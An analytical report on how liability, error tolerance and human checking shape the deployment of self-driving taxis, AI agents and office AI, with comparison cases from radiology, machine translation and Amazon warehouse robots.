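At Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver. Crash victims usually sue that person first, and the carmaker pays if its product was defective or its warnings were inadequate. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when he reached for a dropped phone. His car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

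The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let people use it elsewhere. They were in effect asking the jury to make Tesla pay for not limiting where Autopilot could be used, so the verdict gives carmakers a direct reason to set such limits.

A driverless taxi has no human driver to share the blame. In Texas the automated system is legally the vehicle's operator, but police must send any citation to the owner or the company that holds the authorisation. In California, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Waymo develops the software and runs the taxis, so it can't pass its share of the liability for a crash to a customer at the wheel, though another motorist may still be at fault. In Britain an insurer pays the victim first and can then recover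 the money from whoever was responsible. The person in the driver's seat of a car authorised there has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

Ordinary crashes cost too little to keep a good fleet narrow, and fear of a single enormous judgment is a better reason for caution. Waymo had 11 liability claims over 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million miles. If each claim cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the total would be about two cents a mile. But a judgment as large as the $243 million one against Tesla, spread over Waymo's 271 million miles, would add 90 cents a mile, or $9 to a ten-mile ride. That is more than the $7 a ride left to repay development in the earlier break-even example.

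### Pricing a city without a record

An insurer who covers a fleet in a new city has no local crashes from which to calculate a price. Jang's June 2026 paper on pricing liability tries to borrow the missing evidence from other cities:

1. Jang counts 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimates from Waymo's announcements that the cars drove 116 million miles there in that time.
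2. For a city with a record, the estimate blends its own rate with the average. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, the average was 5.59, and Phoenix's own record gets a weight of 0.455, so its blended rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37.
3. For a new city, Jang divides the map into hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each by its roads, land use, population and past crashes. A small neural network learns to group hexagons where human drivers have similar claim rates.
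4. The model then borrows most from the cities that look most alike. By this measure Boston is close to San Francisco, and Denver to Austin and Phoenix.

| New city | Most similar city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95 per cent interval | Forecast with the software effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
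| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

The forecasts look too low, since even the safest of the four cities had 2.90 crashes per million miles. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99 per cent of the crashes multiplies the rate by roughly six (e^1.81). The last column includes that factor, which brings all three forecasts within the range of the four observed cities.

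The intervals are a bigger problem for an insurer than the medians, since Miami's upper limit is about 250 times its lower one. When Jang hid each of the four cities in turn and predicted it from the others, the similarity measure did no better than treating cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve cities would be needed to show an advantage over a simpler measure. The crash reports also include collisions that were someone else's fault, so they are about 13 times as frequent as liability claims.

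A little local driving changes the estimate a great deal. After a million miles in Miami, the median would fall from 0.68 to 0.30 with no crashes and rise to 2.13 with three. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask a company to start small and to reprice soon afterwards. So liability gives companies a reason to expand area by area even where no permit requires it, but they can keep expanding as their driving record grows.

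### Would the same rules narrow general agents?

Few rules on general agents resemble a taxi permit. California's 2025 law on the largest AI models, SB 53, requires their developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to list the tasks an agent will perform or certify that the agent can't act outside that list. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it attaches duties to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but a general agent can take on most office work without prior approval. Licensed fields such as medicine are the main exception.

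Companies can already be held liable for mistakes made by the AI systems they use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But an AI agent's developer is usually less exposed to liability than a self-driving taxi company. An agent's user has normally accepted a contract that limits what the developer owes, whereas crash victims often have no contract with the taxi company. Courts also compensate physical injury more readily than purely financial loss.

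Suppose lawmakers removed those protections, and a company that earns $3 for each invoice its agent pays had to refund every payment sent to a fraudster, at an average of $20,000. If one payment in 5,000 went to a fraudster, refunds would cost $4 an invoice, so the company would narrow the agent's scope to preparing payments. If a better model cut the error rate to one in 10,000, refunds would cost $2 an invoice and the company would let the agent make payments again.

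One argument is that liability would only slow general agents down, because companies would withhold each power until the agent was reliable enough to use it profitably, and then grant it. Waymo's history fits this argument, since the company bears the cost of its cars' mistakes and has still grown from one city to 15.

The argument is weaker for harms that are very large or hard to price. A developer worth $50 million loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. California deals with a similar problem by making taxi companies prove that they can pay damages. If developers of agents had to carry insurance, insurers would face Jang's problem without a count of miles, and they might well cover only approved actions. That would push agents towards narrow scope even if none of the proposals to require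 it by law were adopted.

Developers could also do what Tesla did and keep the scope wide by making a person responsible for each action. This would suit them if courts treated an agent's user like the driver in Key Largo, who was assigned two-thirds of the blame. An office worker who approves hundreds of payments a day could then be liable for some they barely had time to read.

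## Error tolerance: why office work can use systems that driving cannot

An office worker who has time to read each payment before approving it can use an AI that often gets payments wrong, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can't check the steering. This difference makes it hard to predict the progress of other kinds of AI from the history of driving. Self-driving cars took so long partly because roads produce so many rare situations, and partly because a mistake with nobody watching can kill someone. If the danger of unwatched mistakes caused most of the delay, the delay is a poor guide to work in which people check drafts before using them.

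### When unreliable work pays

Suppose an AI does a task and a person checks the result. This is cheaper than having a person do the whole task when

*a* + *v* + *e*(1 − *d*)*c* < *h*

Here *a* is the cost of running the AI, *v* is the cost of checking, and *e* is the share of results that contain a serious error. The checker catches a share *d* of those errors, each error that gets through costs *c*, and *h* is the cost of the human work. The figures in the examples are invented.

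For example, a company might need a report that an employee would draft for $50. An AI draft costs $1 and checking it costs $10. One draft in ten has a serious error, the checker catches 80 per cent of these, and each missed error costs $100. The expected cost of using the AI is therefore 1 + 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = $13, compared with $50 for the employee.

Checking isn't worthwhile in this case because it costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $8 (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). Without the check, the company would pay an average of only $11 a draft. Checking saves money only if a missed error costs more than $125.

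| Cost of a missed error | AI draft, unchecked | AI draft, checked | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $11 | $13 | $50 |
| $400 | $41 | $19 | $50 |
| $1,000 | $101 | $31 | $50 |
| $5,000 | $501 | $111 | $50 |

The employee is cheapest in the last row only because the model leaves out human error. If one in 20 of the employee's reports also had a serious uncaught mistake costing $5,000, the average cost per report would be $300, and the checked AI would again be cheaper.

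Suppose the AI saves $15 of labour on a taxi ride. Nobody has time to check a steering decision before the car acts on it, so *v* and *d* are both zero. If a failure costs $10 million, the saving covers the losses only when *e* is below 15 / 10,000,000, or 1.5 failures per million rides.

Human error barely changes this threshold, but the threshold is lenient compared with human driving. At the death rate in RAND's calculation, human driving leads to about 0.11 deaths per million ten-mile rides, so a taxi company could break even with a fleet about 14 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. No regulator would knowingly allow that, so the real requirement is much stricter than this threshold.

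The requirement for the report is far looser. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing the errors that the checker finds, so suppose that each one costs $50, the price of writing the report from scratch. The total becomes 11 + *e*(0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100), or 11 + 60*e*, which stays below $50 as long as *e* is below 65 per cent. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still be worth using. The limit is more than 400,000 times the error rate allowed for the taxi, which has to complete nearly six steps of Karpathy's march of nines before it can carry passengers.

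The long delay in self-driving cars is therefore weak evidence about when AI drafts will become useful, but better evidence about when people will be able to stop checking work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

### Programmers with AI tools

Programming is a good place to test the model because programmers already had a system for checking each other's work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can inspect before it joins the main code.

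In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared the pair's output afterwards. As a placebo, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI.

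The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The figure for commits includes agents that work alone, but the figure for releases doesn't, because those agents can't publish software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, developers made 2.4 times as many commits, which is still a much larger increase than the one in releases.

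Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can raise the output of the next stage by a factor of at most

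(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage rise in that stage's output from 1 per cent more code. If *θ* is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, a gain of 26 per cent. The assumption of fixed effort is too pessimistic, as they acknowledge, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

The number of releases also overstates what users gained. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them; the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

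### Checking as the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to checking at one software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The study followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control.

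Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. The researchers more cautiously estimate that AI itself, at April 2026 levels of use, raised output by a factor of 1.46. Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the average effect of adoption ranged from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method. The firm was also close to a best case, with no limits on spending and many new projects. By April it was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool, or roughly $19 per pull request, so *a* isn't always trivial.

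The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. If these figures share a baseline, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

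So checking did become a bottleneck, and the company got round it partly by checking less. This had no obvious ill effects. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, and they weren't especially likely to submit bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and would not show code becoming harder to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden collapse in quality. Skipping the check may even have been the cheapest policy, as it was for the $100 error in the table, if mistakes in the unreviewed changes cost little.

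Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds that human review declined as signs of automation increased. The review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower.

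There is less evidence on how long people spend checking AI work outside programming. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reports that the researcher Neil Thompson, citing the economist Anders Humlum, said about half the time people spend using language models goes to managing them, including quality control and rewriting prompts. If an employee used to take an hour to write a report and now needs 12 minutes to check one, the employee can produce at most five times as many, however fast the AI writes.

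### Why users can't see where a model is reliable

A company can decide sensibly which work to check only if it knows where its AI tends to fail. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that users usually know only a model's average quality, when they need its reliability on the task in front of them. An AI may answer one question perfectly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with equal confidence. His mathematical version works as follows:

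1. Tasks lie along a line. The correct answer varies randomly along it, so that the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are.
2. The AI knows the answers at scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. Between two known points it interpolates.
3. The expected squared error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two. Over a gap of length *X* it averages *X*/6.
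4. The average gap is 1/*λ* long. But a long gap contains more tasks than a short one, so the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/*λ*.
5. The user therefore faces an average error of (2/*λ*)/6 = 1/(3*λ*), twice what the average gap would suggest.
6. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the AI only if *q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*), where *q* is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is higher when mistakes are cheap or easy to check.

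Gans illustrates the fourth step with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, an engineer who reports the 5-metre average gives false reassurance.

AI is much more useful when users can tell in advance which tasks it will do badly. Under Gans's formula, at the threshold where blind use gains nothing on average, a user who can see the errors coming and skips those tasks still gets about a third of the value of an error-free AI. A user who can't see them coming has to check everything or accept some bad results.

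Gans also concludes that unevenness persists as models grow. Twice as many pillars would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and 80 per cent of the walk would still be on the long ones. But both spans would now be under 6 metres, so the whole bridge would be safe. The unevenness persists relative to the average, but eventually stops mattering to a user with a fixed tolerance. Gans assumes that known points fall at random with the same density everywhere. He notes that real coverage varies, which could leave some regions weak even in very large models. The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure any AI system.

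A geofence partly solves this problem for driverless taxis, because passengers don't need to know where the car drives badly. A general office assistant has no such boundary, so its users have to find out for themselves which tasks it does badly, often from its mistakes.

### Office work with no room for mistakes

Some office work tolerates as few errors as driving does. Suppose an AI files court documents for a law firm, saving $200 of labour each time, and a missed deadline loses a case worth $2 million. Without any checking, the AI is worth using only if it misses fewer than one deadline in 10,000. If a $50 check catches 99 per cent of the misses in time, the saving falls to $150 per filing but the expected loss falls by 99 per cent, so the AI is worth using as long as it misses fewer than about one deadline in 133, a limit 75 times looser.

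That benefit disappears if the agent files at two minutes to midnight with nobody on duty. Error tolerance therefore depends less on whether the work happens in an office than on whether someone can check it before it causes harm, and for much less than it costs to do the work. A company that lets an agent send payments or delete records at any hour loses most of the advantage that office work has over driving.

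### Supervised driving and misplaced trust

Driving can also use unreliable software if a person supervises it. Tesla sold driver assistance for many years before it had a driverless service of any size.

In the cost model, a good supervisor keeps *d* high, but for driving *v* is about as large as *h*. A person may need ten minutes to check a report that took two hours to write, but supervising a 30-minute drive takes at least 30 minutes. Supervised driving can therefore be sold as a comfort to people who would be in the car anyway, and it saves a taxi company no labour. The Associated Press's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calling such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

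Supervisors also stop paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo with steering and speed assistance. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Those who drove after the system's last software update were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time they used it.

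In the other study, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, first warnings per mile rose by 26 per cent, while warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time and then go back to what they were doing. Both studies were small, and neither measured crashes.

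Some owners trust these systems far beyond their design. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, reported by CBS News, 53 per cent of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42 per cent of those with Autopilot and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that the name "ProPILOT Assist" suggests an aid to the driver, though the three groups also differed in age and sex.

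Trusting a driving system too much can be fatal. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, hit a stopped Honda at nearly 75 mph in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary vehicles on a Philadelphia highway, killing two people. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk, so the system was not the only cause. Skores (2026) reports that the cars' driver monitoring missed glances away from the road, and that Ford pointed out investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

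A better AI system can lead to more errors in finished work if the people checking it become less careful. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 per cent of its work and a careful checker catches 80 per cent of them, so 2 per cent of the work goes out wrong. A new version makes errors in only 3 per cent of its work, but the checker now trusts it and catches just 20 per cent of them, so 2.4 per cent goes out wrong. Approving a pull request without comment may be the office equivalent of nudging the steering wheel to satisfy a car's attention check, though a reviewer who writes nothing may still have read the code carefully.

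Offices can safely measure *d*, the share of errors their checkers catch. A company can slip 200 drafts with known errors into the normal queue and count how many the checkers catch. If they catch 160, *d* is about 0.8, give or take 6 percentage points. A carmaker can't safely run a similar test, because it would have to put stopped cars in front of its customers to see who brakes.

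## Radiology, translation and warehouses as comparison cases

Radiologists, translators and warehouse workers all worked alongside machines before driverless taxis carried paying passengers. People made confident forecasts about each trade, and enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened. If a pattern from driving also appears in these trades, it is probably not specific to driving.

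### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. That forecast has held up much better than his advice to stop training radiologists.

AI software for radiology came quickly. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, at least on its makers' test. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Mousa counted over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about three-quarters of all cleared medical AI devices.

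Most of these models do a much narrower job than a driverless taxi. A typical one looks for a single finding in a single type of image, such as rib fractures in a chest CT scan. A radiologist using software for a modest part of a day's work would have to switch between dozens of models, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a report. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of scans in the US. Developers need many annotated examples, so they build models for common scans.

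Radiology's long tail includes rare diseases and ordinary ones that look unusual. Mousa describes a pneumonia model that faltered on mild cases, and another model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image. Training sets make this worse, since they usually leave out blurry images and uncertain diagnoses. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and record-keeping, and a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital.

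IDx-DR, a medical product, handles rare cases much as a robotaxi company does. It looks for eye damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the back of the eye (so it isn't strictly radiology), and the FDA lets it work without a doctor reading the image. Its operating domain, to use the driving term, is limited to adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and it needs two photographs of sufficient resolution. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software has to make the equivalent of a safe stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Its maker also compensates clinics for damages caused by the software's mistakes, provided the clinics have kept to the stated conditions. Most malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed.

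Software that assists a radiologist avoids these restrictions but has a mixed record. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74 per cent of American mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In an experiment published in 2004, specialists who saw the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts caught 68 per cent. The gap was largest for cancers the software missed, probably because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Drivers make a similar mistake when they stop watching the road because a driving system is on.

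Newer software has done much better in MASAI, a large Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskiest images.

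| MASAI result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The last row matters more because it counts cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that the first screening missed. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance, but the result rules out the AI procedure being more than about 18 per cent worse on this measure. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software mainly decided which ones needed a second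 reader.

With results like these, we might expect hospitals to need fewer radiologists. Instead, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. (Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent in that decade, so the real increase was closer to 9 per cent.)

Mousa gives three reasons why demand for radiologists held up: models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers discourage unsupervised use, and reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing other work. If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else, each radiologist could handle at most 1 / (1 − 0.36)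 ≈ 1.56 times as many scans, so a 56 per cent increase in demand for scans would keep them all employed.

When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans faster, and imaging per insured patient grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Emergency doctors also order scans when they lack time for a full examination, and to reduce their own legal risk, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

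The 36 per cent figure may be out of date, though. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading were 90 per cent of the job, the same formula would let each radiologist handle ten times as many scans, and no plausible increase in demand would offset that. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece in a radiology publication, replies that this would shift the risk to patients. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

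General models might eventually cover the whole range of scans, which hundreds of narrow models now cover only in part. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five general AI models with four qualified radiologists and four trainees on 50 deliberately difficult cases. Each had to name one specific diagnosis from the images, with half marks for a partly correct answer. The radiologists scored 83 per cent and the trainees 45. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30 per cent, and the worst, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1.

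Those models date from August 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. In November 2025 the same laboratory reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51 per cent, ahead of the trainees' 45. But the 45 is doubtful, because Datta and colleagues' breakdown by type of scan gives the trainees 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays, an average of 56. By that figure, Gemini 3 Pro was still slightly behind.

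RadLE tested no narrow models, so it doesn't show whether general models have overtaken them. A pneumonia detector can't name an arbitrary disease, but a hospital screening mammograms doesn't need a tool that can. In MASAI, a narrow tool did very well on a common, standardised examination, while in RadLE, general models did worse than experts on cases chosen for being hard.

### Translation

Forecasts about translation are much older. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few dozen Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules. The project's leader suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding ended. The 1954 demonstration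 had worked because its designers chose the sentences, much as a company might choose the route for a ten-mile demonstration drive.

The first systems to translate ordinary text reasonably well were trained on huge collections of translated sentences. From about 2016, the best of them were neural networks. They were narrow in both training and ability, because they were trained on little except translations and could only translate. Google reported that its neural system made, on average, about 60 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor on isolated simple sentences.

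In 2018 Microsoft claimed to match professional translators on Chinese news stories. Other researchers repeated the comparison with whole documents, and the raters preferred the human translations. Many of the rare, difficult cases in translation depend on how sentences relate to each other. For example, the English "you" can become either the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie* in German. If the only sign that the speaker is addressing her boss comes three paragraphs earlier, a system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess.

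Language models handle such clues better because they can process a whole document and were trained on all kinds of text, including text about bosses. The best record of how they compare with dedicated translation systems comes from the annual shared test run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its 2023 results were subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and its 2024 results were subtitled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet", where LLM means large language model and MT means machine translation.

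The winner in 2024 depended on the judging method. The organisers first ranked every entry with automatic metrics, which are programs that estimate a translation's quality. They could get human judgements of only 10 to 15 systems for each language pair, and kept the automatic ranking as final for the rest, according to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024).

Tower, a language model that the translation company Unbabel had adapted for translation, did better in the automatic ranking. Professional annotators preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general Anthropic model with no special adaptation, which came first in nine of the 11 language pairs. Tower's entry had generated many candidate translations and kept those that a quality metric scored highly, so a ranking by similar metrics probably overstated its quality.

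*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the next test, which was made harder with more complex texts and whole documents of several paragraphs. For most language pairs, professional annotators marked each error in a translation and then gave the translation an overall score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, again a general model, was in the leading group for most of the pairs that people judged.

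Small differences between the leading systems don't mean much, because translation is hard to judge. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human annotators and large variations between languages and types of text. On some tasks, a language model agreed with the human annotators as well as they agreed with each other. But professional annotators rated general models highly in two successive years and across many languages, so that result is less likely to be noise.

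Translation is therefore the clearest case here of general training beating narrow training. The WMT result isn't evidence for general scope, because Claude and Gemini had the same job as the dedicated systems, which was to translate a text. A company can build a translation service on a general model and restrict it to translating. Many people ask a general assistant to translate an email and then write the reply, which reduces demand for separate translation programs but doesn't show that they translate worse.

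Translators have done worse than radiologists. *Lost in Translation*, a 2025 paper by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Each additional percentage point in the use of machine translation was associated with about 0.7 points slower growth in translator employment. The paper estimates that the country would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs, a large number given that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 78,000 interpreters and translators.

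Places that took up machine translation early may have differed in other ways, so the estimate is uncertain. But most of the period came before ChatGPT, so dedicated translation systems were probably responsible for most of the slowdown. Narrow systems can reduce the demand for workers without handling rare cases, as long as they are good enough for customers who would otherwise have paid for a translation of moderate importance.

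Translation differs from radiology in several ways that help explain the different outcomes. Anyone can use a machine translation of a menu or product review without a licensed professional's signature. A bad translation of a review does little harm, so the error-cost model implies that it isn't worth paying anyone to check it. Translators also spend most of their day reading or rewriting text, so they have less other work to fall back on than radiologists do. Contracts, medical leaflets and court interpreting are different, and professional translators keep more of that work.

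### Warehouse robots

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, and by October 2026 it had more than a million robots, most of which move things. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that only a few thousand are arms that can pick up goods or packages.

The mobile robots succeeded because Amazon left the difficult part of the job to people. A low robot drives under a set of fabric shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the right item. The robot only lifts shelves, so it doesn't need to recognise a shampoo bottle. Amazon also keeps the floor private, flat and almost free of people, which a city can't do for taxis to anything like the same extent. (Proteus, introduced in 2022, was the first of Amazon's robots able to move freely among staff.) Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that,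 by Amazon's account, its traffic-coordination software, DeepFleet, has cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent.

Picking up arbitrary objects has gone much more slowly. In 2015 Amazon invited university teams to build robots to take items from a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), which surveyed the 26 teams, concluded that the technology was mature enough "to explore automating simple warehouse tasks". That modest forecast and an Amazon robotics director's 2019 estimate that fully automated warehouses were at least ten years away have both held up well. The winning robot in the last contest, in 2017, had to pick from a container of 32 items, half of which its designers first saw only 45 minutes beforehand. It succeeded in 72 per cent of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt.

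Vulcan Pick is Amazon's robot for the real shelves, which are harder. A typical bin holds two to eight items behind elastic bands, some of them perhaps identical, and a building may hold millions of different products. Park, Kulick and colleagues, in *Vulcan Pick*, describe how it works:

1. Cameras elsewhere in the warehouse photograph each bin. Software decides which items the robot could identify and reach, and sends the other requests to people.
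2. A mobile robot brings the shelves to the picking station.
3. One arm hooks the elastic bands and holds them aside.
4. A second arm photographs the bin and compares the contents with stored pictures of the product. It then grips the target with suction and draws it out, watching for neighbouring items that start to come too.
5. The item drops onto a conveyor, and a third arm puts it into a container for packing.

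Park and colleagues report a success rate above 90 per cent over a six-month deployment. The rate depends heavily on which requests are in the denominator. The table uses figures from Huxiu (虎嗅网) for January to March 2025, when the robot completed 4,690 picks.

| What counts as a request | Number | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reached for the item | 5,157 | 90.9% |
| The software sent the request to the robot | 6,561 | 71.5% |
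| Any customer request, if 80 per cent suit the robot | about 8,200 | about 57% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because 80 per cent is the most that Park and colleagues claim for the first step. Most of the losses in the second row came before the arm touched anything, when the robot couldn't manage the bands or find a safe way to grip. It then released the shelves, and a mobile robot had to carry them to a person. The extra trip adds to congestion on the warehouse floor, but that is far less serious than a road accident.

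Putting items away seems somewhat easier than taking them out. *Stow* (2025) reports on 100,000 attempts by another Amazon robot, which pushes existing goods aside with a metal plank and slides the new item into the gap. It succeeded in 85.9 per cent of attempts. In 9.3 per cent it kept hold of the item and could try again later, and in the other 4.8 per cent something went wrong, usually because an item ended up on the floor. The robot succeeded 91 per cent of the time when it only had to use free space, but 67 per cent when it had to make room first.

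In March 2025 the stowing robot put away 224 items an hour, nearly as many as the 243 averaged by workers on the same floor. It damaged about one item in 410, and its engineers expect that damage must stay very rare for the robot to make commercial sense. They worry less about attempts that fail with the item still in the gripper, which waste 18 to 20 seconds each on average. The software deliberately attempts some risky placements, because a robot that tried only easy ones would send away half-empty shelves.

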